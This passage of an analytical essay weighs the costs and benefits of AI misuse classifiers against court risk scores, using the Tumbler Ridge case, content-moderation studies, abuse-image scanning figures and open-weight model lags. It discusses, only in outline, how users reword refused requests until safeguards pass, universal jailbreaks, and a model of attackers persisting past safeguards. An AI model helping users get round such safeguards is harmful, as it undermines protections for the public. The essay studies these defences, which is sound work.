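A researcher who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or use another tool. Banning a user or reporting someone to the police has much more serious consequences. The Tumbler Ridge shooting of 10 February 2026, described earlier, is the best-documented case in which an AI company had to consider reporting a user to the police.

The conversations that OpenAI's systems had flagged described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic. The company banned the account and considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so, the Associated Press reported in *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). People at the company therefore made the decision that is now criticised, after the classifier had worked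 as intended.

The exact threshold is not entirely clear. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes it as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", but OpenAI's letter to the Canadian government used the phrase "credible and imminent planning". A believable plan with no date would meet the first test but fail the second.

The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. Banning a dangerous person can also make them harder to track, because the company can no longer link their new conversations to their old ones.

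OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. In September 2026 the province sued the company in California for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Without that history, outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers decided reasonably on the evidence they had.

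This case is known because it ended in a massacre. Many other users may have written similar things as fiction, in anger or out of curiosity, and never hurt anyone. Judging whether the company should lower its threshold and report many more people requires knowing how many of these users it would report to the police.

A simple calculation shows why a report needs stronger evidence than a refusal. Acting on a flag is worthwhile if

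p × s × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the user is planning an attack, s is the chance that the action prevents it, H is the harm of the attack, and C is the harm of taking the action against someone harmless. Suppose that a wrongful police report counts as 1 unit of harm, a wrongful refusal as 0.001 and an attack as 1,000. Suppose also that a report prevents one planned attack in ten, and a refusal only one in 100, because the person can look elsewhere. A refusal is then worthwhile if p is above about 1 in 10,000, while a report requires about 1 in 100.

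The numbers are invented, and someone who gave more weight to preventing attacks would set both thresholds lower. But with these values, the evidence for a report has to be about 100 times stronger. The threshold for a ban falls somewhere in between, since a harmless user may lose their saved work and a tool they need for their job.

A report also requires an estimate of p, the chance that a particular person will act. The published accuracy figures measure how well software recognises harmful text, whereas estimating p is much closer to what a criminal risk score tries to do. A classifier could label every violent conversation correctly and still be bad at predicting who will act.

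The lawsuit adds to the pressure on reviewers to avoid blame, and they could respond by reporting more and more people.

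## The evidence from automated content moderation

Social media platforms have moderated users' posts automatically for years, on a scale that lets researchers measure what users do next. AI companies have published nothing comparable about their misuse classifiers. But most research on platforms measures behaviour on the platform rather than harm outside it.

### From a score to an appeal

A platform typically runs each new post or comment through a classifier, which scores how likely the text is to break a particular rule. In 2022 Facebook had two score thresholds for comments that might threaten or incite violence. If a comment's score passed the first, Facebook hid it from everyone except people who changed a setting to show all comments. If the score also passed the second, Facebook immediately deleted the comment and warned its author. It also blocked authors who had recently broken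 the rules from posting for a day.

The score does not always determine the outcome. Users can report a comment that scored below the threshold, and other software may exempt one that scored above it. For some material, human reviewers check what the software has flagged. According to heise online's *50 million times right*, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires platforms to explain every moderation decision and let users contest it.

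### Comments just above and below the threshold

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) tests the effect of deletion by comparing comments that scored just above Facebook's deletion threshold with comments that scored just below it. Stevenson and Doleac used the same method, regression discontinuity, at Virginia's sentencing cutoff. A platform could instead leave up a random group of comments that it would normally delete, but some of them might hurt people, and malicious users could exploit the exemption.

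Because Facebook also deleted some comments below the threshold and spared some above it, the researchers had to adjust for how much the threshold mattered:

effect of deletion = (Y₁ − Y₀) / (D₁ − D₀)

Y₁ and Y₀ are the average numbers of later violations just above and just below the threshold, and D₁ and D₀ are the shares of comments that Facebook deleted. Suppose Facebook deletes 60 percent of comments just above the threshold and 10 percent just below it, and commenters just above it later commit an average of 0.05 fewer violations each. The threshold changes the outcome for only half of the comments, so each deletion prevents about 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 violations.

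The data covered 412 million public comments by 1.3 million American adults between June and August 2022. For each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within five percentage points of the threshold, and gave more weight to comments that scored closer to it. They did the same for each thread (all the comments under one post). A violation here is a later comment that Facebook hid or deleted. The table shows the main results, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

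| Outcome | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| First-time offender's violations in the next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| First-time offender's posts and comments in the next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| Later violations in threads of up to 20 comments | 1.5 | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |
| Later comments in threads of up to 20 comments | 27.7 | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |

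Deleting a first-time offender's comment roughly halved their violations in the following week. This was partly because they wrote about a third less, but their comments also became less likely to break the rules. In short threads, other people's violations fell too, perhaps because the deletion kept an argument from developing. Longer threads showed no clear effect.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion had a lasting effect on rule-breaking but only a temporary one on commenting. The evidence is better for the effect on rule-breaking. Deletion prevented an estimated 0.19 violations per first-time offender over 28 days. If the samples are comparable, about 60 percent of those were prevented in the first week, so the effect probably weakened without reversing. Over the same period, posts and comments fell by an estimated two only, but the margin of error ranged from a fall of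 ten to a rise of six.

Hiding a comment had no clear effect on any of these outcomes. The estimates for first-time offenders are precise enough to rule out more than a tiny reduction in violations during the following week.

The main weakness is that Facebook's own system counted the violations. If people learned to phrase threats so that the classifier missed them, the study would record an improvement. Arrest records pose a similar problem for studies of risk scores. The results also apply only near the deletion threshold, and people who post much more violent comments may respond differently. However, the study may understate the effect of deletion, because Facebook was already hiding many of the comments just below the threshold.

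The same design suits almost any system that acts on a score. The operator needs only the scores, the decisions and a record of what happened next, and the study doesn't require removing anyone's protection. Manipulated scores, which Stevenson and Doleac checked for in Virginia, would be a bigger worry with AI models. A user can reword a refused request until it gets through, so a study of misuse classifiers would have to start from each user's first attempt, as the Facebook study used each person's first comment near the threshold.

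### Filters that users don't notice

Two randomised trials have since tested whether hiding content changes behaviour. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports both trials, which tested filters on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours who join under their real names. Each trial had 100,000 users, half with a filter and half without.

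Nextdoor's first filter, in 2022, hid a comment only after a user reported it and a classifier predicted that moderators would remove it. By then many people had read the comment, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12 percent. The second filter, tested from November 2023, used Perspective, a Google classifier that rates the rudeness of a text from 0 to 1. Nextdoor scored posts and comments almost as soon as users wrote them and kept those scoring 0.70 or more out of the newsfeed. Views of offensive posts fell by 95 percent.

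Neither filter measurably changed how often people visited, how much they read or wrote, or how much offensive content they produced. The researchers argue that the second trial rules out a weak filter as the explanation.

The figures from the two trials leave more room for doubt. Neither filter changed much of what a typical user saw, though the trials defined "offensive" differently. In the second trial, users without the filter viewed an average of about 148 posts each, of which 0.085 were offensive. The second filter removed about 0.25 offensive views of posts and comments per person, compared with 0.28 for the first.

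Offensive writing was also too rare for the trials to measure well. With 50,000 people in each group, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.018 standard deviations. For offensive comments in the second trial, that is about 0.001 per person, compared with an average of 0.002, so the filter could have cut offensive comments by nearly half without the researchers detecting it. The result for visits is more informative. The researchers would probably have detected a change of more than about 6 percent, which offers some reassurance to platforms that worry about losing users.

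Grüning and Katsaros think that deletion works better than filtering because it comes with a warning, while people whose comments are filtered never find out. They cite an earlier Twitter trial in which a prompt to reconsider an offensive reply made users less likely to post it and less likely to post offensive tweets later. The explanation is plausible, but Facebook also deleted worse comments than it hid, so the two groups of commenters may have differed.

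A filter can be worthwhile even if it changes nobody's behaviour. An insult does much of its harm when someone reads it, so reducing views may be a benefit in itself. But the worst harm from a threat or a call to violence may come later and somewhere else.

### From posts to crimes

Evidence about harm outside the platform is scarce. The most relevant study that Grüning and Katsaros cite, by Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2024), examined Germany's NetzDG law, which required large platforms to remove illegal posts quickly. The law was associated with fewer hateful posts and fewer hate crimes. This suggests that moderation can affect offline violence, but the law covered decisions by both people and software, so the study can't isolate the effect of automated moderation.

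Most other research on moderation is observational, according to *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025), and its results are mixed. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) reports that the same measure can affect users differently and that no measure works well for every purpose. One study it cites found that posts with warning labels received more engagement than posts without them, though a platform may be more likely to label posts that are already popular.

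Substitution is a particular problem for studies of bans. When Reddit, a discussion site, banned several communities in 2015, hate speech fell among the users who stayed. Users who left may have continued posting it on other sites, which a study of Reddit alone would not measure.

### Meta's mistaken removals

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that its software would focus on finding illegal content and serious violations, and that it would rely more on user reports before acting on less serious ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gives mistaken removals as one reason for the change. The company removed millions of pieces of content every day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, not counting action against large-scale spam.

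Meta later reported that weekly enforcement mistakes had fallen by more than 90 percent, and that in the third quarter of 2025 more than 90 percent of its enforcement actions on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct (Particle.news, *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*). Better accuracy can explain only part of the fall, since cutting the share of mistaken removals from 20 percent to 10 percent would only halve the number of mistakes at the same volume of removals. The rest must have come from removing much less content or from counting mistakes differently.

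Even with precision of about 90 percent, Meta counted more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in that quarter, as Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. The company also described these mistakes as less than 0.1 percent of everything users published. Both percentages can be correct, because precision is a share of removals and the 0.1 percent is a share of all content. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that the number of mistakes can rise while precision stays the same if the company acts on more content.

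None of these figures counts the harmful posts that Meta now leaves up. Particle.news reports that adult nudity and sexual activity became more common on Meta's platforms. The new policy might be the cause, but there was no comparison group. Social Media Today, a trade publication, concluded that outsiders can't tell whether the change has done more good than harm.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

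In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, nearly 50 million. These figures, from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), cover removals, account suspensions and reductions in visibility, whether software or a person made the decision.

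The share of appeals that succeed can differ from the error rate across all moderation decisions, because people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Users appeal 50 of the wrongful removals and 117 of the 900 correct ones. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they reverse 50 of 167 decisions, or 30 percent, although the error rate is only 10 percent. Dividing the 50 reversals by all 1,000 removals gives 5 percent, which is too low because users never appealed the other 50 wrongful removals.

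The reversal rate can also change when accuracy does not. If the platform made appeals easier and 400 of the other 900 users appealed instead of 117, the rate would fall to 11 percent. This matters in practice because the Commission has been pressing platforms to make appeals more accessible, as RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) describes. Real reviewers also make mistakes in both directions.

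A better method is to have people check a random sample of all removals. Meta's *Precision metric* describes a version of this in which two people may label the same item and a third settles any disagreement. But Meta still chooses the reviewers and writes the rules they apply. The DSA allows users to take a dispute to an outside body, and *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that such bodies have reviewed more than 1,800 cases.

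### Detecting images of child abuse

Being wrongly reported to the police for possessing images of child abuse is much worse than having a comment wrongly deleted. Several large platforms scan for such images and send what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation that passes reports to police around the world.

Platforms use hash matching to find known abuse images. Software turns each image into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of images that people have already confirmed as abuse. Hash matching can't detect new images or adults trying to groom children, so platforms need a classifier for those.

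The difference matters because the base rate is low. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) states that Microsoft scanned 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023 and identified about 32,000 as abuse material, fewer than three in a million. It also cites an estimate that PhotoDNA, the most widely used matching tool, wrongly flags at most one image in 50 billion. At that rate, Microsoft could expect less than one false alarm that year.

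A classifier for new images, made by the organisation Thorn, has a reported false positive rate of 0.1 percent. On the same 11.7 billion items, it would produce 11.7 million false alarms, more than 360 for every abuse image Microsoft found. The classifier's reported precision is 99 percent, but with that false positive rate, at least 9 percent of the scanned items would have to be abuse images for precision to be that high.

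Companies must report their error rates to the Commission, but each calculates them in its own way.

| Company | What it counts as an error | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | A match to a known image that human reviewers reject | 1.14% | 0.54% |
| Yubo, a social app | A flag on which moderators take no action | 20% | 13% |
| Meta | An item restored after an appeal, as a share of all items acted on | 0.32% | 0.12% |

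Meta's low figures do not show that its software is more accurate than Google's. In 2023 Meta acted on 3.6 million items from EU users. Users appealed about 254,500 of those decisions, and Meta restored about 11,600 items, or 0.32 percent of the total. That is the true error rate only if everyone with a good case appealed and won. Some people may be too frightened or ashamed to contest an accusation of this kind. LinkedIn reported an error rate of 0 percent, based on zero appeals and zero reversals.

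### How many reports were useful to the police?

Germany's federal police received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, of which 106,353, or 52 percent, concerned something that might be a crime under German law. The figures come from *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), published by the interior ministry (BMI), the federal police (BKA) and the commissioner on child sexual abuse (UBSKM). Some material that breaks a platform's rules or American law may be legal in Germany, so the other 48 percent were not necessarily software errors. That distinction may not matter much to a person whose private messages reached the police.

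According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, the federal police forwarded only about 16,000 cases to state authorities. This suggests that there were far fewer investigations than reports. The other 90,000 relevant reports weren't necessarily useless, because several reports can concern the same person.

Denmark's figures support the same conclusion. Between 2022 and 2024, the reports it received rose by 44 percent, from 7,556 to 10,918, while the cases its police opened fell by 15 percent, from 2,474 to 2,097. In 2023, Sweden ran a national operation to clear low-priority reports, some from as early as 2018. When police have more reports than they can investigate, additional reports may delay urgent cases.

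A matching tool can also correctly flag an illegal image but wrongly cast suspicion on the person who sent it. Some parents find such an image on their child's phone and forward it to other parents or a teacher as a warning, to try to stop the abuse. Since a change in the law in 2024, German prosecutors can again drop such cases, according to the Bundesregierung's *Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder* (2025), a written answer from the German government to parliament. The answer also gives the example of people whose phones automatically downloaded an image from a group chat. The government does not know how many cases prosecutors have dropped for these reasons.

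### Does scanning protect children?

The Commission infers that reports from companies helped to identify a significant number of victims. That is very likely true, since some countries count children whom they identified from NCMEC reports. But the totals are much weaker evidence than they appear. Germany accounted for 19,344 of the 22,473 identified children that EU countries recorded in 2024, and its figure covers child abuse in general, including cases with no connection to the internet. Austria counted only children identified from NCMEC reports, and it recorded six from 18,276 reports.

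Convictions are no easier to trace, and the European Commission acknowledges that it can't clearly link them to reports across the EU. Only Estonia and Sweden confirmed that all the convictions in their figures resulted from NCMEC reports. Sweden recorded 123 in 2022, 95 in 2023 and 14 in 2024, though the later figures may be low because cases take time to reach a final judgment.

It also says that the data are insufficient to determine whether the benefits of scanning private messages justify the intrusion, but finds "no indications" that they do not. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning, cites the same gaps in *Chat control evaluation report* to argue that lawmakers should not make the scanning rules permanent when nobody has shown that they work. The two sides disagree largely about who should bear the burden of proof.

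The EU law that allowed companies to voluntarily scan private messages lapsed on 3 April 2026 while governments and the European Parliament argued over its replacement, according to The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026). If some services stopped scanning and others did not, researchers could compare them, but they would need a better outcome measure than the number of reports, which falls when companies stop looking, whether or not there is less abuse. NCMEC reports about the EU from messaging and email services fell from about 1,015,000 in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024, and NCMEC attributes a global decline in reports partly to services adopting encryption and ending detection. A useful study would have to follow each investigation that began with an automated report and determine whether the police found a child in danger, and whether they would have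 found that child without the report.

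## Which lessons carry over from courts to AI classifiers

A misuse classifier, like a risk score, improves outcomes only if it is accurate, it changes decisions, those decisions change behaviour, and the good outweighs the harm. In courts, the problem has often been that judges overrode the score or that bail made little difference to what defendants did. A classifier avoids some of these problems and makes others worse.

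### What a classifier can see

An AI classifier assesses a request that already exists, which is easier than predicting a defendant's behavior, as a bail score does, and does not require the person's age, job or criminal record. Some of the objections to risk scores therefore do not apply. The classifier does not refuse a request because the user is 19, and if it is trained on written rules, it does not learn from arrests that partly reflect where the police patrol.

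A request does not reveal its purpose. The Next Web's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that bad actors exploit this by presenting dangerous requests as ordinary research. Defendants can't disguise their criminal records in this way. A user can also keep rewording a request until the classifier allows it, then tell others how. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) warns that safeguards may become less effective after launch, when far more people are looking for weaknesses.

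Companies can also respond much faster than courts. Kentucky replaced its pretrial instrument two years after making risk scores mandatory. Export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, and it brought the model back with a new classifier less than three weeks later (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that retrains its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered bypasses.

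Updating a classifier quickly helps only with failures that somebody notices, and a company whose model answers a dangerous request rarely learns what the user did next. Frequent updates also make a classifier harder to study. The Dane County trial took more than six years from its first hearing to its final results, and by then a company would have replaced its classifier many times.

### Rare misuse and false alarms

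Dangerous requests are probably much rarer than reoffending, which can cancel out even a large advantage in accuracy. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the standard formula for precision:

precision = (p × t) / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the base rate, t is the share of harmful cases that the system catches, and f is the false positive rate. If p is tiny, most flags are false unless f is tiny too.

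The table is an illustration. The bail score has the same invented error rates as the earlier example of 1,000 defendants, but the base rate is now Dane County's rearrest rate of 28 percent. The classifiers' error rates and the number of dangerous requests are also invented.

| | Bail score | Classifier | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 10 million | 10 million |
| Harmful cases | 280 | 100 | 100 |
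| Share of harmful cases caught | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 22% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Correct flags | 140 | 95 | 95 |
| False flags | 160 | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 47% | 0.9% | 9% |

Nearly half of the bail score's flags are correct, compared with fewer than one in 100 of the first classifier's. This is true even though the bail score misses half of the people who would be arrested again and its false positive rate is more than 200 times the classifier's. To match the bail score's precision, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one in 90,000 harmless requests.

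The same thing happens with real detectors. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested software meant to detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. One detector had an AUC of 0.88, well above the usual range for court instruments. When 2 percent of cases were attacks, its precision was 7.6 percent, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. When 0.1 percent were attacks, its precision was 0.4 percent.

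Precision also depended on which harmless cases the test included. At the same 2 percent attack rate, precision was 11.7 percent when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9 percent when all were deliberately difficult. For misuse classifiers, difficult cases include the work of vaccine researchers and security staff. A company that tests its classifier mainly on everyday conversations may therefore greatly underestimate how often it will block these people's requests.

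Researchers sometimes assume that misuse is much more common than it probably is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as early-warning monitors for unethical behaviour, uses a base rate of 8 percent. It sets a target of catching at least three quarters of the bad cases with a precision of at least 70 percent, and concludes that none of the models it tested balanced the two well enough for reliable use. At a base rate of 8 percent, a monitor that caught exactly three quarters of the bad cases could wrongly flag nearly 3 percent of the harmless ones and still meet the precision target. If only one request in 100,000 were dangerous, as in the table, it could wrongly flag about three harmless requests in a million.

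### From a refusal to a police report

Even a precision of 0.9 percent may be acceptable if flagged requests are only refused or answered by a weaker model. About 10,000 harmless requests out of 10 million would be flagged, and most of those users would lose a few minutes. If the company instead reported every flagged user to the police, officers would receive about 10,000 reports about people who had asked for nothing dangerous.

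Even a correct flag does not show that someone is planning an attack. Suppose that each flagged request comes from a different person and that one in ten of the people who send dangerous requests intends to act. Then about one flagged user in 1,060 is planning an attack. Under the invented figures used earlier, refusing was worthwhile if more than about one flagged user in 10,000 was planning an attack, and reporting to the police was worthwhile if more than about one in 100 was. Refusing is therefore easily justified, but the share of flagged users planning an attack is only about a tenth of what a police report requires. Even with the better classifier, the share is about one in 115, still slightly too low to justify a report.

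Human review can make a classifier's flags accurate enough to report to the police. If reviewers dismissed 99 percent of the first classifier's false flags and kept 80 percent of the correct ones, they would send the police about 176 reports. Seven or eight of those would concern someone planning an attack, and that rate, about one in 23, passes the test for a report. But the reviewers would have to read more than 100 harmless conversations for every dangerous one, and frequent false alarms can lead staff to overlook a true one.

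Waiting for a second flag helps less than it might seem, because false flags are not independent. A virologist whose first question sets off the classifier will probably set it off again with the next. A harmless user's chance of two false flags in a row is therefore higher than the one in a million that independence would imply.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is very few for a service with so many users, so the company evidently does not pass on most of what its software flags. OpenAI gave no breakdown, and outsiders can't tell how many of the referrals concerned a real threat.

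British Columbia's lawsuit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting could raise that number without making any flag more accurate. The suit, which the local school board joined, relies on a duty to warn that no court has applied to an AI company. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, stresses that all of the suit's claims are still untested.

### A filter instead of a judge

Judges often overrode risk scores, but no one overrides a classifier that blocks automatically, so every flag changes what the user receives unless the main model would have refused anyway. Software also does not gradually return to earlier practices, as Kentucky's judges did.

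The drawback of a classifier working alone is that nobody can make an exception. The better judges in the mid-Atlantic study used information that the formula left out, but a classifier can't call a laboratory to ask whether a request is genuine. Approved-user schemes help only people who apply in advance and qualify.

Human discretion has also moved to the people who write a classifier's rules and set its threshold, and their choices apply to every user at once. A harsh judge affects one courtroom, and a defendant may get a more lenient judge next time. Under Fable 5's original biology rules, every ordinary user with a question about a lab result faced the same obstacle.

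One advantage of this concentration is that a company can correct a bad rule with a single update, whereas Kentucky would have had to persuade hundreds of officials to change their behaviour. But someone who finds a gap in the company's rules can use it everywhere they apply. Fooling one judge doesn't help a defendant with the next.

### How much harm does a refusal prevent?

Even if a classifier is accurate and nobody overrides it, a refusal may make no difference to what the user eventually does. The number of harmful acts it prevents is roughly

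harm prevented = D × q × s

where D is the number of dangerous requests caught, q is the chance that a request would have led to harm, and s is the chance that refusing it stops the harm. The product q × s is the share of caught requests for which the refusal matters. It corresponds to the share of responders among defendants, which researchers put at about 5 percent in Dane County.

Suppose the classifier in the table catches 95 of the 100 dangerous requests (D = 95), one in ten of those would have led to an attack (q = 0.1), and a refusal stops one in 100 of those attacks (s = 0.01). The expected number of attacks prevented is 95 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.1. Catching all 100 requests would barely change this, while raising s to 10 percent would multiply it by ten. Published tests of classifiers mostly measure D, but the number of attacks prevented may depend far more on q and s.

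The four groups that Imai and colleagues use for defendants help show who the responders might be. Refusal prevents no harm when the user is a curious student, who would not misuse the answer, or a skilled attacker, who would manage without it. It works on people who would misuse the answer and would not get equivalent help elsewhere, such as novices who give up easily. It could also backfire, for example if an angry user moves to a service where nobody is watching for signs of violence.

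A safeguard that can be broken can still stop such people. Clymer and colleagues built a model in which getting past safeguards takes time and some would-be attackers give up. It covers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. Suppose that ten people a year try, that five of them would persist for at least 50 days, and that one of those would persist for 110. If an unprotected AI model gives anyone who lasts 50 days a 10 percent chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.5 a year. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, only one person lasts long enough, and the expected number falls by 80 percent, to 0.1.

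The same method can estimate how quickly a company must react. In one simulation, the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit after somebody discovers a universal jailbreak, because each attack takes a long time to prepare. A developer that responds within a month would be in time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning works poorly for harms that need only a few requests or can happen within days. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Nobody has good data on how long would-be attackers persist, so the 80 percent in the example could as easily be 10 percent.

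### Switching to an open-weight model

A user who gets a refusal can try another AI model, whereas a defendant who gets cash bail can't go to another court for better terms. The most important alternative models are open-weight ones, which anyone can download, modify and run. Once people have copies, the developer can't monitor their use, ban users or keep a classifier switched on.

The leading open-weight models also have few built-in limits. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Price isn't much of a barrier either. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with a comparable closed model.

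The value of a refusal therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares scores on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, scored 160 points, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April. The leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

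AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The shorter figure comes from self-contained hacking tasks and the longer one from simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI used different tests, so its later estimate does not show that the lag has grown again.

The lag in general ability seems shorter. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind on 3 December, counting from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Companies may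 have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Raschka's figures imply that from 4 November anyone could download a model with a higher general score than Fable 5, which Anthropic had released with classifiers in place less than five months earlier. A higher general score does not show that the downloadable model is as good as Fable 5 at hacking or biology, but the short gap suggests that a safeguard on one model can lose much of its value within months.

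A refusal matters only if the closed model could help with something that open-weight models can't. A blocked user who needs only the abilities of last spring's best models can use an open-weight model instead, so s is close to zero. If the task needs the abilities of the newest models, the user has to wait or give up. In the example of would-be attackers who run out of patience, if an open-weight model gave the same help after 70 days of work, nobody would need to spend 110 days getting past the safeguards, and everyone willing to spend 70 days could get that help.

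Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious people. His argument is strong for abilities that open-weight models already have, but weaker for the newest abilities. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

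Substitution may also be less of a problem in biology. Anthropic's tests, as The Next Web describes them, found that Fable 5 could give a would-be bioweapon maker capabilities that "they could not find anywhere else". If that was true at launch, refusing such requests closed off the only source. The estimates of the lag in cybersecurity can't show how long Fable 5 will remain the only source in biology.

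Substitution also reduces the damage from false positives, because a harmless researcher who gets a refusal can download the same open-weight model an attacker would. But the researcher may be less willing to do so if an employer restricts which software staff can use or if the work needs the best model available.

### What delay and extra effort are worth

The usual reply to the substitution argument is that a delay is valuable even if everyone eventually gets the same abilities. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good.

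Suppose a new hacking ability would lead to ten extra break-ins a month if every model offered it freely. A classifier that delays attackers' access to it by six months prevents up to 60 break-ins. If defenders do nothing in that time, the rate then rises to ten a month and stays there. If they fix three quarters of the weaknesses the ability exploits, the rate rises only to two or three a month, so the delay keeps preventing break-ins after it ends.

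Defenders have to get fixes to users as well as write them, and their head start is worth less if attackers can use the fixes to find the flaws. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the updates reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000, well within the budget of the novices in the model by Clymer and colleagues.

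Open-weight releases provide some of the best available evidence on what refusals prevent, because people can then freely do what classifiers had tried to stop. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that GLM-5.3 had reached the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. If little did change, q may be low. An attacker with a working exploit still has to get victims to visit a malicious website, for example, and then find a way to profit from the attack.

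Lambert largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) at the end of the month, but admitted to being nervous after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks. Epoch AI's index also rates GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview (160 against 165), so the test he had in mind may not have fully begun. A quiet month could mean that the ability is less dangerous than people feared, or that defenders used the months since April well, in which case the delay worked as intended.

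### When the possible harm is very large

The best argument for accepting weaker evidence for AI classifiers than for court instruments is that the classifiers may prevent much worse harm. A missed court date is a nuisance, while a biological attack could kill thousands of people. In the earlier formula for net gain, a very large b can make up for a very small r.

The invented figures from the police-report example show how much difference this makes. They assign 0.001 units of harm to a wrongful refusal and 1,000 to an attack, so the first classifier's 10,000 wrongful refusals do 10 units of harm. If one in ten of the dangerous requests it catches would have led to an attack, and a refusal stops only one in 100 of those attacks, the classifier prevents an expected 95 units of harm. It is well worth having, even though 99 percent of would-be attackers find another way and more than 99 percent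 of its flags are false.

If only one dangerous request in 1,000 would have led to an attack, the benefit falls to about 1 unit and the classifier does more harm than good. Nobody knows which value is closer to the truth. Counting attacks would not resolve this, because under either value the classifier would prevent less than one attack for every 10 million requests. Even in Dane County, where courts recorded every new arrest, the trial was far too small to detect the effect implied by its responder estimate.

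One response is to choose cautious values throughout. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations which do this can result in "crying wolf" and burden companies for no reason. A company's choice of a wide safety margin places a similar burden on users. A large enough imagined harm would justify blocking almost any biology question, so anyone who argues from the size of the harm also needs some evidence that the blocked answers would have helped an attacker who could not easily have found them elsewhere.

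## What should be shown before a classifier is deployed

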